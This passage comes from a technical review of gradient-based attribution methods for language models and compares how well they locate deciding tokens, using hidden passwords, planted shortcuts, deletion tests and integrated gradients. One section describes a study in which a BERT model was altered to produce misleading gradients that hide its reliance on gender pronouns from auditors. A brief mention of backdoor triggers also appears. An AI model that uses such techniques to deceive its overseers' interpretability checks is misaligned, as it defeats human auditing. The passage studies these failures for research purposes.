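| ABO | 41.75 | 31.72 | 25.54 | 18.83 | 45.34 | 15.43 | 38.89 | 15.44 |

On LLaMA-2-7B, the hit ratio of gradient norm falls from 11.49% at 1,000 tokens to 2.28% at 4,000. Scoring all tokens equally would give 7.50% and 1.88%. Gradient times input starts slightly higher than gradient norm but falls to 1.68%, below the 1.88% from equal scoring. No existing method puts more than 22% of the score on the relevant tokens at 1,000 tokens, or more than 6% at 10,000. ABO does much better but still leaves about 85% of the score on irrelevant text in the longest prompts. Most hit ratios were a little lower when the answer had several tokens.

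A high hit ratio wouldn't prove that a method had found the password. In Zhang and colleagues' printed example, the message has 17 tokens and the query 19, so about half of the roughly 75 relevant tokens belong to the system prompt. A method could reach 100% by putting its whole score on "You are a helpful AI chat bot". The figures for gradient times input also depend on how negative scores are treated, which the description of the method doesn't specify.

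A low hit ratio doesn't prove that an attribution is diffuse, either. Zhang and colleagues show a heat map from AT2 in which much of the misplaced score falls on common function words, punctuation and sentence breaks. These scores are more concentrated than an even spread, but no more useful for finding the password.

### Dilution and loss of contrast

Suppose that k of the n tokens in a prompt are relevant and that each scores, on average, r times as much as an irrelevant token. The share of the relevant tokens is then

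share = rk / (rk + n − k).

The share can fall through dilution, where n grows while k and r stay the same, or through a loss of contrast, where r shrinks. Only a loss of contrast means that the method separates relevant tokens from irrelevant ones less well than before.

The published figures are enough to separate the two. Equal scores give a share of k/n, so 7.50% of 1,000 tokens implies that k is about 75 for LLaMA-2-7B, and the longer prompts imply the same number. Solving the formula for r gives

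r = share × (n − k) / (k × (1 − share)).

For gradient norm at 1,000 tokens, r is 0.1149 × 925 / (75 × 0.8851), or about 1.6. The next table gives r for two methods. Zhang and colleagues do not report these values, which are calculated from their published averages and only approximate the average contrast in individual prompts.

| Contrast r | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
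|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, LLaMA-2-7B | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | – | – |
| Gradient norm, Mistral-7B | 1.5 | – | 1.4 | – | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Gradient norm, DeepSeek-14B | 1.2 | – | 1.1 | – | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| AT2, LLaMA-2-7B | 3.3 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 3.7 | – | – |
| AT2, Mistral-7B | 3.3 | – | 6.8 | – | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| AT2, DeepSeek-14B | 3.1 | – | 5.6 | – | 6.6 | 6.4 |

Most of the decline in the hit ratio comes from dilution. If gradient norm's contrast on LLaMA-2-7B had stayed at 1.6, the hit ratio would still have fallen from 11.49% to 3.0% at 4,000 tokens, not far above the actual 2.28%. On Mistral-7B, gradient norm's contrast hardly changes with length.

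The difference is clearer for AT2. On LLaMA-2-7B, its share drops from 21.15% to 6.62%, although its contrast is slightly higher at 4,000 tokens than at 1,000. On Mistral-7B, its contrast more than doubles while its share falls to about a quarter. Zhang and colleagues describe the falling hit ratios as a collapse in accuracy, with several methods approaching random performance. That description fits gradient times input on LLaMA-2-7B, but AT2 separates relevant from irrelevant tokens better in Mistral-7B's longest prompts than in its shortest.

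The scores lose some contrast on LLaMA-2-7B, where r falls for all seven methods between 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. LLaMA-2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens, so the model itself may behave differently near that limit.

For the relevant tokens to hold half of the total score, the contrast r would have to be (n − k)/k. This is about 12 at 1,000 tokens, 52 at 4,000, and 138 at 10,000 with the 72 relevant tokens in the Mistral-7B prompts. ABO's contrast reaches about 25 at 10,000 tokens. Gradient norm's contrast is below 2.5 in every case, so its attribution will be diffuse in long prompts even if it favours the right tokens.

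### A flat attribution can still rank tokens usefully

Because contrast is an average, it doesn't determine the ranking. If every relevant token scored 1.2 and every irrelevant one scored 1, the ranking would be perfect, although 75 relevant tokens in a 4,000-token prompt would hold only 2.2% of the total. The ranking could be poor at the same contrast if the scores varied widely within both groups.

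Zhang and colleagues tested the ranking on a multiple-choice task from LongBench, a collection of tasks on long texts. They removed the lowest-scoring tokens and measured how often the model still answered correctly. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-14B in percent.

| Method | 10% removed | 50% | 90% | 95% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 59.0 | 45.5 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient norm | 80.5 | 79.6 | 41.0 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
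| Gradient times input | 80.2 | 79.3 | 41.2 | 9.8 | 3.8 |
| TDD | 78.4 | 77.3 | 39.1 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| AtMan | 81.8 | 80.9 | 54.1 | 34.1 | 9.1 |
| AT2 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 | 9.5 |
| ABO | 82.3 | 81.7 | 65.1 | 51.2 | 15.6 |

The model still answers 79.6% of the questions correctly when the half of the tokens with the lowest gradient norms is removed. This is 34 points more than with equal scores, which give no reason to remove one token before another. Accuracy falls by less than one point as the share of tokens removed rises from 10% to 50%. The model can therefore do without most of the tokens in the lower half of the ranking, even though the hit ratios of gradient norm, on other models and another task, are close to those of equal scores.

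The top of the ranking is much less useful. In this test, the top 5% of tokens by gradient norm seldom contained enough for a correct answer. With the other 95% removed, accuracy fell to 10.1%, compared with 36.2% with AT2 and 51.2% with ABO. Qwen3-8B and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model gave the same pattern. In a prompt of 4,000 tokens, the top 5% would be 200 tokens, which is already a lot to read through for a cause.

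Part of this drop probably occurs because pruning damages the text. With equal scores, accuracy falls to zero, which is worse than guessing on a multiple-choice task, so the model may no longer have had a readable question. Comparing the methods is still informative because they all removed the same number of tokens.

### Does the irrelevant text influence the answer?

The hit ratio counts every score on the filler text as an error because Zhang and colleagues assume that it has no causal influence on the output. Their check that the model answered correctly doesn't establish this, since filler could make the right answer less probable without changing the model's answer. If the filler does have an effect, some of the score on it is correct.

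*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) comes close to testing the assumption. The prompts contained one statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", a query about the code, and filler made of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Liu compared the probability of the right code with and without filler. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of text, the probability typically fell by less than 1% of its original value. Three other small models gave similar results up to 4,000 tokens. The exception was OLMo-2-1B, where 2,048 tokens of text reduced the probability to about 57% of its original value.

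Accuracy was much lower when Liu filled the same space with statements of the same form as the message, some of which gave a different code for the river. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy on all five models was 97% or higher if no other statement was about the river, and between 25% and 52% if at least one was. Scores on such rival statements are correct, because the rivals do lower the probability of the right answer. Many real prompts contain rivals, such as two versions of the same document, so a hit ratio that counted only the correct version as relevant would be misleading.

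These findings support the assumption for the password test, where the filler contains no other password, but they don't prove it for every word. Liu measured the effect of all the filler at once, so the effects of individual words could have cancelled out, and the neutral filler was artificial rather than ordinary prose. Other text can also draw a good deal of attention away from the relevant statement with little effect on the answer. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the answer's probability hardly fell until attention on that statement had dropped to about half its level in a short prompt.

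Filler can matter more when the model has to reason about what it finds. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted essays between a problem's description and the question about it. With 30,000 tokens of text, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems word for word, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%. Performance also fell when Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank spaces, and when they masked the filler so that the model couldn't attend to it but the remaining tokens kept their positions.

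Liu disputes the interpretation of the masking result because masking leaves long gaps between positions, which a model doesn't encounter in training. In the code-retrieval task, masking neutral filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same filler visible didn't lower it at all. But in Liu's own test, 4,096 tokens of blank spaces lowered accuracy on exam questions from 59.1% to 36.0%, so length does seem to matter for some tasks and some kinds of filler.

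Even a real effect of length wouldn't justify high gradient scores for the filler, because the gradient estimates the effect of changing the word at one position, not of changing the number of tokens. If only length matters, replacing one filler word with another doesn't change the output, so a faithful score for that replacement would be zero.

Models may use the function words and punctuation that received so much of AT2's score to store information about their context. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, trained a model to reconstruct the preceding text from the internal vectors of a single token. This worked best for determiners and punctuation and worst for nouns. The paper also reports that deleting common function words from a set of long-text questions lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B from 42.0% to 33.4%, while deleting only punctuation lowered it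 to 37.7%.

Their deletions affected the relevant sentences as well as the filler, so the drop doesn't show that a comma in the filler matters. Such a comma would mostly store information about irrelevant text, so most of the score on filler in the password test is probably an artefact of the methods. A summary of a long report, however, could depend on nearly all of the report's text.

### Comparing methods with the same amount of text

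Outside such tests, nobody knows in advance which tokens are relevant, so researchers measure faithfulness by altering the text according to the scores and recording how much the output changes. Two such measures, soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness, randomly replace some embeddings with zeros. They treat each score as a probability, so the scores must be between 0 and 1. Soft sufficiency keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, and a good attribution should leave the output close to the original. Soft comprehensiveness removes each token with that probability, and a good attribution should change the output a lot.

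If D is the distance between the new output distribution and the original one, and D₀ is the distance when every embedding is zero, then

soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀,

soft comprehensiveness = D / D₀.

Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that these measures can favour diffuse attributions. The average score equals the expected fraction of tokens kept in the sufficiency test, so an attribution with many high scores keeps more of the text. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores beat every established method in the comparison on soft sufficiency, simply because they left more of the review intact. They kept 80 words on average and scored 0.132, compared with 21 words and 0.087 for plain gradients, and 18 words and 0.089 for integrated gradients.

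Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power α, chosen so that the resulting scores average to a target π. This preserves the ranking and makes every method keep the same expected fraction of the text. The invented example below applies this correction to two attributions of a four-token text, with π = 0.5.

| | Original scores | Tokens kept on average | α | Adjusted scores | Tokens kept on average |
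|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.46 | 0.95, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 | 2 |
| Diffuse | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.77, 0.41, 0.41, 0.41 | 2 |

Before the adjustment, both attributions keep the first token equally often, but the diffuse one also keeps most of the other tokens. Afterwards, both keep two tokens on average, but the concentrated one keeps the first token more often, so it gets the better result if that token determines the output.

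Huang and Chan varied π from 0.05 to 0.95 and averaged the results over five datasets, using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. With the amount of text controlled, every established method had a higher average sufficiency than random scores on both models, and no method was clearly best. The results for comprehensiveness were weaker. Plain gradients and gradient times input were well above random scores on one model and slightly below them on the other. On the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, plain gradients were slightly above random scores, but gradient times input and integrated gradients were below them.

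Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the highest average comprehensiveness on all three models. It combines gradients with attention inside the network. For each layer, the score of token i is

max(0, λᵢ Σ_c w_c vᵢ_c),

where vᵢ is the token's value vector, λᵢ is a weight based on how well its key matches the query, and w_c is the gradient of the logit with respect to entry c of the attention output. In the single-head example of "a dull film", using the attention weights for λ, this would give "dull" a score of 2 for the negative class and the other two words zero. Grad-ELLM avoids the floor there because it multiplies by the token's value and keeps the sign until the end. In practice, Huang and Chan replace the attention weights with less sharply peaked ones, which makes the attribution denser.

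The evidence for Grad-ELLM's lead is thin. On the two smaller models, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.919 and 0.520, against 0.887 and 0.517 for the next-best method. The larger lead comes from one dataset of yes-or-no questions. On the other four datasets, raw attention and value zeroing, which removes tokens' value vectors, averaged about 0.57, and Grad-ELLM averaged 0.55. Huang and Chan also chose Grad-ELLM's number of layers for each dataset and model using the same measures as in the comparison, while most of the other methods ran with default settings.

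Huang and Chan checked whether their adjusted measures still reward density. Random scores were the most evenly distributed but did poorly, so density alone isn't enough for a good result. An informative attribution might still gain from being denser. Grad-ELLM had less of an advantage in tests that remove or add words in order of rank. On Llama-3.1-8B, it did better in these tests, on average, with the original, more sharply peaked attention weights. They explain that a little noise easily swaps the order of words in a dense attribution.

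The established methods and Grad-ELLM beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Someone looking for a cause would want them to do so at much smaller values, where only a few words remain. The test is severe at those values because the random removal often discards even the highest-scoring token. Huang and Chan leave open whether the models need more context to do the task or the methods rank the wrong words highest. Prompts in which one word decides the output can help separate these explanations, because the researcher knows which word should rank first.

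## Do the rankings find a word that is known to decide the output?

In a film-review sentence from Bastings and colleagues, attribution methods ranked "eastwood" anywhere from highest to lowest. Nobody could tell which ranking was right, because nobody knew how much the model relied on the name. The researchers therefore added artificial tokens to texts so that the tokens decided the label, trained classifiers on those texts, and checked where each method ranked the tokens.

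### Planting a shortcut

Classifiers also pick up shortcuts from ordinary data. BERT models trained on film reviews, for instance, learn to ignore most of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". Bastings and colleagues imitated three types of shortcut, using tokens that never occurred in the original texts:

- A single token fixes the label. A text with #0 has label 0, and a text with #1 has label 1.
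- A token fixes the label only in context. #0 and #1 have the same meaning, but only if a third special token also occurs in the text.
- The order of two tokens fixes the label. If #0 comes before #1, the label is 0, and otherwise it is 1.

The protocol then has five steps:

1. Copy some of the real texts, insert the shortcut tokens at random positions and set the label that the shortcut dictates. These extra texts make the dataset 20% larger.
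2. For the shortcuts with more than one token, also insert one of the tokens alone into some original texts without changing their labels, so that the token by itself predicts nothing.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain a shortcut and have the label it dictates.
5. Score the tokens of these texts with each attribution method and see where the planted ones rank.

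The fourth step shows whether the planted tokens decide the output. The models trained on mixed data reached at least 99.7% accuracy on every such test set, while the models trained on the original data reached 50%, which is chance. The rest of the text therefore gives no usable information about the label, and the models trained on mixed data follow the shortcut whatever the other words are. On ordinary texts, the planted shortcuts lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points. Other words might still shift the logit a little without changing the predicted label, so they may deserve some score, but they shouldn't outrank the planted tokens.

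Bastings and colleagues use two measures. Precision at k, where k is the number of planted tokens in a text, is the fraction of the k highest-ranked tokens that are planted, averaged over all texts. Mean rank is, as before, how far down the ranking a reader must go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. If a text has two planted tokens and they rank first and ninth, precision at 2 is 50% and the rank is 9. Neither measure depends on a token's share of the total score.

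### Gradient norm works on BERT but not on an LSTM

The tests used three datasets. SST2 has sentences from film reviews, averaging 20 tokens each, IMDB has whole reviews about ten times as long, and Toxicity has Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. The two models were BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text token by token. The table gives precision at k in percent. "One", "context" and "order" stand for the three types of shortcut.

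| Model and method | SST2, one | context | order | IMDB, one | context | order | Toxicity, one | context | order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm (L1 or L2) | 99 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 87 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| BERT, mean of the gradient | 41 | 44 | 42 | 41 | 38 | 41 | 41 | 45 | 44 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 29 | 58 | 31 | 59 | 35 | 50 | 41 | 43 | 47 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 71 | 58 | 71 | 99 | 64 | 61 | 70 | 50 | 47 |
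| BERT, LIME | 98 | 88 | 77 | 99 | 77 | 71 | 100 | 59 | 78 |
| LSTM, L2 norm | 95 | 50 | 51 | 100 | 50 | 52 | 37 | 54 | 56 |
| LSTM, mean of the gradient | 28 | 23 | 28 | 25 | 27 | 20 | 59 | 48 | 60 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 100 | 76 | 92 | 100 | 35 | 81 | 100 | 68 | 88 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 100 | 88 | 71 | 100 | 71 | 81 | 100 | 71 | 78 |
| LSTM, LIME | 100 | 84 | 85 | 100 | 66 | 80 | 100 | 85 | 66 |
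| Random order (LSTM) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 6 |

On BERT, the gradient norm finds the planted tokens almost every time, although other researchers had dismissed it as too simple because it has no sign. Even in the hardest case, long reviews with a context token, its mean rank rounds to 2, the best possible value for two tokens. When it missed a planted token there, the token usually ranked only a few places lower.

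On the LSTM, the same norm finds about half of the planted tokens when there are two, typically ranking one at the top and the other much lower. In the long reviews with a context token, a reader would have to go through 22 tokens on average to find both. This resembles the earlier example of min(a, b), where the gradient assigns the whole score to one of two necessary inputs.

On the LSTM, gradient times input beats the norm in seven of the nine tests and ties it in one, single tokens in IMDB. It is perfect on single tokens, but on IMDB with a context token its precision drops to 35% and its mean rank is 212, worse than the 161 of a random order. Planting only single tokens would have made the method look reliable.

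Precision can also make a ranking look worse than it is. With single tokens in Toxicity, the L2 norm on the LSTM has a precision of only 37%, but the mean rank is 2, so the planted token is rarely far from the top.

### Why the choice of score changes the ranking

Gradient times input had low precision on BERT because it often gave the planted token a large score with the wrong sign. With single tokens in SST2, the planted token ranked first in 29% of texts, and its mean rank was 17. Its average rank in the other 71% must have been (17 − 0.29)/0.71, or about 23.5. These texts have only slightly more than 20 tokens, so the planted token was usually either first or close to last, where a signed ranking puts large negative scores.

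BERT's normalization step probably explains this, although Bastings and colleagues don't discuss it. Before the first layer, BERT adds a position vector to each embedding, subtracts the sum's average from each of its numbers, and rescales the result to a standard size. Adding the same amount to every number in an embedding therefore has no effect on the output. The mean of the gradient measures the effect of this change, so it is zero for every token apart from rounding error. Gradient times input measures the effect of scaling the whole embedding up or down, which the rescaling largely undoes. What remains of either score tends to be largest where the gradient is largest, but its sign carries little information about the word.

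The norm doesn't have this problem because it ignores signs. Bastings and colleagues suggest that it also succeeds on BERT because skip connections may make the gradient less noisy than in an LSTM. The L1 and L2 norms gave almost the same results. But averaging the derivatives can ruin the result, which they say explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who averaged, had found planted single tokens in SST2 only 12–13% of the time.

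For plain gradients, it hardly matters whether one explains the logit f or the probability p. In a classifier with two classes,

derivative of p = p(1 − p) × derivative of f,

and the factor p(1 − p) is the same for every token in a text, so the order stays the same. Integrated gradients averages along the path from the neutral input, and the factor differs from point to point. It is largest where p is one half and almost zero where the model is certain, so most of the score comes from the part of the path where the prediction changes. The table gives the results for logits. With probabilities, the precision of integrated gradients on BERT for single tokens falls from 71% to 48% in SST2 and from 70% to 28% in Toxicity.

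The choice of neutral input has an even larger effect. For BERT, the table's figures for integrated gradients use the mask token as the neutral input, which gave 99% on single tokens in IMDB. A vector of zeros gave 59%, the same as gradient times input, and the padding token, which fills up short texts, gave 28%. Calculating the gradient at 1,000 points on the path instead of 100 seldom changed much.

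LIME's precision depends on similar choices. On BERT, with single tokens in Toxicity, it rose from 67% to 98% when the number of altered texts rose from 100 to 1,000. With a context token in SST2, precision was 88% when LIME replaced words with the unknown-word token, but 62% when it used the mask token. Bastings and colleagues think this is because the classifier's training on the task included unknown words but not the mask token.

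A test with a more realistic rule also favours gradient times input on LSTMs. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020), in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, assembled artificial medical records from sentences in real ones. A record counted as a case of sepsis if it mentioned an infection and at least two of six signs of inflammation, all without negation. In one of their LSTMs, ranking by the absolute value of gradient times input recovered 50.2% of the words the rule uses, compared with 38.2% for the L2 norm and 33.5% for the sum of the derivatives. The three methods came in the same order in their other LSTMs.

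These percentages may understate how faithful the scores are. Under the rule, two signs of inflammation are enough, so deleting any one sign from a record that mentions five wouldn't change the label. A faithful attribution could give each of the five a low score, but Sushil and colleagues count all of them as words the method should find.

The planted-shortcut results come from one training run per model, so small differences between methods could be due to chance. The shortcuts are also perfectly reliable, which real cues seldom are. Using precision at k requires knowing how many tokens to look for, but a developer who doesn't know that a shortcut exists would have to decide how far down the list to read.

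### Deleting the lowest-ranked words

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, deleted words from the bottom of the ranking instead of checking the top. At each step, they calculated gradient times input for every remaining word and removed one of the lowest-scoring words. They stopped when any further deletion would change the model's prediction. One would expect the important words to remain.

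They tried this on three tasks: answering questions about a passage of text (SQuAD), answering questions about a picture (VQA), and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). They shortened only the question or the second sentence and left the rest of the input unchanged. On average, 2.3 words of each question remained in SQuAD and VQA, and 1.5 words of each second sentence remained in SNLI. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", but the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

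People could no longer do the tasks well with these shortened texts. Their score on SQuAD fell from 80.6 to 31.7, and their accuracy on VQA fell from 76.1% to 40.6%. When Feng and colleagues showed them a SQuAD question shortened using the ranking beside one cut to the same length by removing random words, they preferred the first only 53.7% of the time.

Much of this nonsense comes from the model. In the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", "Broncos" had the lowest score, although the passage also described where the other team practised. Without the name, a person could not answer the question, but the model still gave the right answer with about the same confidence, so the low score was correct. Feng and colleagues also report that gradient times input selected the same words for removal as deleting each word in turn.

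Retraining the models supports this explanation. Feng and colleagues trained them further to make less confident predictions on the shortened texts while keeping their performance on normal ones. The same deletion procedure then left an average of 5.0 words in SQuAD questions instead of 2.3, and people's score on the shortened questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6. The Tesla question, for example, shrank to "spend Astor money on?" this time. The attribution method was the same, so the change must have come from the model.

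The experiment also shows a limit of ranking single words. In another question, about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third, after only one low-ranked word had been removed. Feng and colleagues scored words by deleting them, so the change isn't an error in the gradient. A word's importance depends on which other words are present, so a ranking made on the full text can be out of date after a single edit.

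### Comparing models that make the same predictions

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, compared different models' word rankings on the same texts. Each classifier was a pretrained model, such as BERT, with a few new layers on top that produced the label. They trained each classifier twice with different random starting values for the new layers, and the two versions agreed on the vast majority of predictions. A third version, which they call untrained, had random values in the top layers but kept the first version's weights below them.

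For each text on which both models made the same prediction, the overlap is the number of tokens in the top quarter of both rankings divided by the number in the top quarter of at least one. The table gives this overlap in percent, averaged over four pretrained models and four datasets. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by running the model on incomplete versions of the text.

| Method | Two trained models | Trained model and model with random top layers |
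|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |

Zafar and colleagues seem too harsh when they conclude from the first column that the methods fail the test because models that behave the same should have the same attributions. An overlap of 68% means that the two lists have about 81% of their tokens in common, whereas two random lists would share 25%. Some disagreement may also be correct. If a review praises a film in several ways, one model might rely on "superb" and the other on "moving", and both would classify the review as positive. Zafar and colleagues mention such redundancy as a possible cause of the disagreement.

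The second column is worse for the gradient methods. Replacing the top layers with random values changed KernelSHAP's rankings a lot, and they overlapped less than those of the two trained models in 15 of the 16 combinations. The outputs of the trained and partly randomized models therefore depended on different words, but their rankings by gradient norm were about as similar as those of two trained models, possibly because the norm mostly reflects the layers that the models share. In the formula for a single attention head, for example, the attention weight multiplies the whole gradient, and replacing the layers above the head doesn't change that weight.

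Zafar and colleagues also removed tokens from the highest-ranked down until the prediction changed. With BERT on IMDB, they had to remove 46% of the tokens when ranking by gradient norm, 39% by integrated gradients, 10% by KernelSHAP and 58% in random order. In Bastings and colleagues' test, the norm had found planted tokens almost without error in the same kind of model and review. But in an ordinary review, many words support the prediction and others oppose it, and the norm ranks both together, even though removing an opposing word strengthens the prediction. Signed scores should avoid this problem, but gradient times input did worse than the norm in most of these tests, perhaps because its signs are unreliable on BERT.

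All the methods also beat a random order on the model with random top layers. Zafar and colleagues count this result as another failure, but even a model with random layers responds to some words more than others, and a faithful method should find those words. Beating a random order in the deletion test therefore doesn't show that a ranking reveals anything the model has learned about the task.

### A model with misleading gradients

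In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) gave a BERT classifier an extra component that hardly affected the output but had large gradients for words they chose. The altered model made the same prediction as the original for 99% of texts in sentiment analysis, and for 98% when deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

In one version, the target was the first word of the text. In the original sentiment model, that word had the highest absolute gradient-times-input score in 8.3% of sentences. In the altered model, it ranked highest in 99.5% of sentences and held 67.8% of the total score on average. SmoothGrad scores were almost as easy to manipulate. The altered model's attribution is concentrated rather than diffuse, but the first word has almost no effect on its prediction.

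The score is still correct as a derivative, because the altered model's output does respond steeply to a tiny shift in the first word's embedding. But it poorly predicts what happens when someone changes the word. Wang and colleagues showed this with HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose replacements. A single replacement changed the original sentiment model's prediction for 31.7% of texts. It took two replacements to change the altered model's prediction for a similar proportion, because HotFlip typically began by replacing the first word.

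The change had little effect on integrated gradients, which gave the first word the highest score in 2.2% of sentences before the alteration and 2.8% after it. Wang and colleagues explain this by the fact that two models with identical outputs for every input must have identical integrated gradients. But that is true of plain gradients too, so the more likely explanation is that integrated gradients average over the path, which makes a steep slope near the actual text count for less. However, when Wang and colleagues also trained the original part of the sentiment model to have small gradients, integrated gradients ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of sentences.

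Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies, using data that encouraged it to rely on gender. In the original model, gender pronouns scored 15% above the average token by gradient times input. After Wang and colleagues altered the model to raise the gradients of common function words, the pronouns scored 56% below average by the same method, but remained above average by integrated gradients. This matters for anyone who audits a model built by someone else, and Wang and colleagues recommend combining several different methods. They present the alteration as a worst case, and it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such gradients.

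### Agreement in language models

The tests so far used classifiers or models that select an answer. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, tested attribution on models that predict the next word, using grammar to determine which words should matter. After "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", a model should predict "are" rather than "is" because "companies" is plural, though the singular nouns "U.S." and "Europe" could lead it to predict "is". An attribution passes the test if the noun it scores highest agrees in number with the verb the model chose, even if that verb is wrong. A second set of tests applied the same idea to "he" and "she".

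A next-word prediction also depends on meaning, since the model has to choose a verb as well as its form. Ding and Koehn therefore replaced the model's last layer with one that predicts only singular or plural, or only gender. The table gives the percentage of tests passed for a 16-layer transformer with 247 million parameters. The first three rows use gradient times input to combine the numbers for each word. Guessing would pass about half the tests.

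| Method | Number, newspaper sentences | Number, constructed sentences | Gender, long documents | Gender, constructed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 55 | 72 | 67 | 78 |
| SmoothGrad | 84 | 90 | 96 | 99 |
| Integrated gradients | 73 | 85 | 83 | 81 |
| Vector norm of plain gradients | 60 | 67 | 51 | 48 |

The vector norm is no better than guessing in the gender tests, although the gradient norm was almost perfect on BERT in the planted-shortcut tests. The two results are compatible because the planted-shortcut tests only require a score to separate the planted token from words that don't matter. In a sentence with a plural and a singular noun, both nouns may affect the choice of verb, and only a signed score can show which noun supports it.

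SmoothGrad greatly improved the signed scores but hardly changed the results for the norm. On an LSTM, plain gradients passed 29% of the gender tests on long documents, and SmoothGrad passed 80%.

Ding and Koehn also checked whether the scores stay stable when they should. Replacing "nun" and "son" with "woman" and "boy" shouldn't change how the model predicts "he" or "she". For the transformer, the scores before and after such replacements had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.78 with SmoothGrad and 0.37 to 0.55 with plain gradients. They also trained a smaller, four-layer transformer to imitate the large one. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.69 with SmoothGrad, but only 0.10 to 0.29 with plain gradients. The low figures may partly reflect real differences between the models, since a smaller model could reach the same prediction in another way.

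The grammar test assumes, without changing the text to check, that a model which gets the verb right relies on suitable nouns. In one example, the smaller transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, and all three methods gave the highest score to a singular noun that wasn't the subject. Either the methods were wrong or the model had used the wrong noun, and replacing each noun in turn could show which. Ding and Koehn also varied the number of layers, the width and the number of attention heads, and found no clear pattern in how the quality of the scores changed. They advise testing a method on the exact model one wants to explain.

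### Current models that generate text

The gradient norm's near-perfect result on BERT may not hold for current generative models. In Zhang and colleagues' hidden-message test, the norm did little better than giving every word an equal score. However, that test used long prompts and measured share of the total score rather than rank, so the planted-shortcut result could still hold for short prompts. Most current generative models also normalize a copy of each vector and carry the original forward unchanged, so signed scores don't cancel at the input as they do in BERT. The norm may therefore have less of an advantage over signed scores in these models.

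More recent work gives some support to integrated gradients. *GrAInS* (2025) uses attribution to choose the tokens for building steering vectors, which are added to a model's internal vectors to change its behaviour. It reports that integrated gradients gave more reliable attributions than plain gradients or SmoothGrad, both in language models and in models that also take images as input. This differs from the result on BERT, where the gradient norm was best, but a method could be good for steering without ranking the deciding word first. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), integrated gradients concentrated on a planted trigger word in a language model. The paper treats this result as a qualitative check rather than proof of a cause.

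Each token a generative model writes also needs its own attribution, and Huang and Chan point out that the spread of the scores can differ greatly from one token to the next. A method that finds the deciding word for the first token of an answer may therefore spread its scores much more widely for the tenth.

The part of a prompt that decides the answer may also be longer than a word. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) uses prompts that contain several examples of a task, from which the model has to infer the rule. If the examples turn two tokens into four, for instance, the rule could be to add two tokens or to double the number. A further example in which three tokens become six shows that the rule is doubling. The paper includes exactly one such example in each prompt and tests whether attribution methods can identify it when the model applies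 the right rule.

Finding the deciding example is harder than finding a planted token, because that example determines the rule only in combination with the others. The scores of all the tokens in an example must also be combined. Adding up gradient norms can give a long example a higher total than a short one from the noise floor alone.

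## Does comparing the text with a neutral input sharpen the ranking?

Integrated gradients compares the model's output for a text with its output for a neutral input, or baseline, and divides the difference among the tokens. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* because a plain gradient can miss an input that has already had its full effect. When Bastings and colleagues tested it on BERT with planted shortcuts, its precision ranged from 47% to 99%, and a different neutral input could cut the best result to 28%.

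### Adding up gradients along a path

If F is the model's output, x the real input and x′ the baseline, the score of the number xᵢ is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α rises from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real text. The integral is the average derivative along that line, and the factor in front is the total change in xᵢ. A token's score is the sum of these products over all the numbers in its embedding. In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because its output was highly nonlinear.

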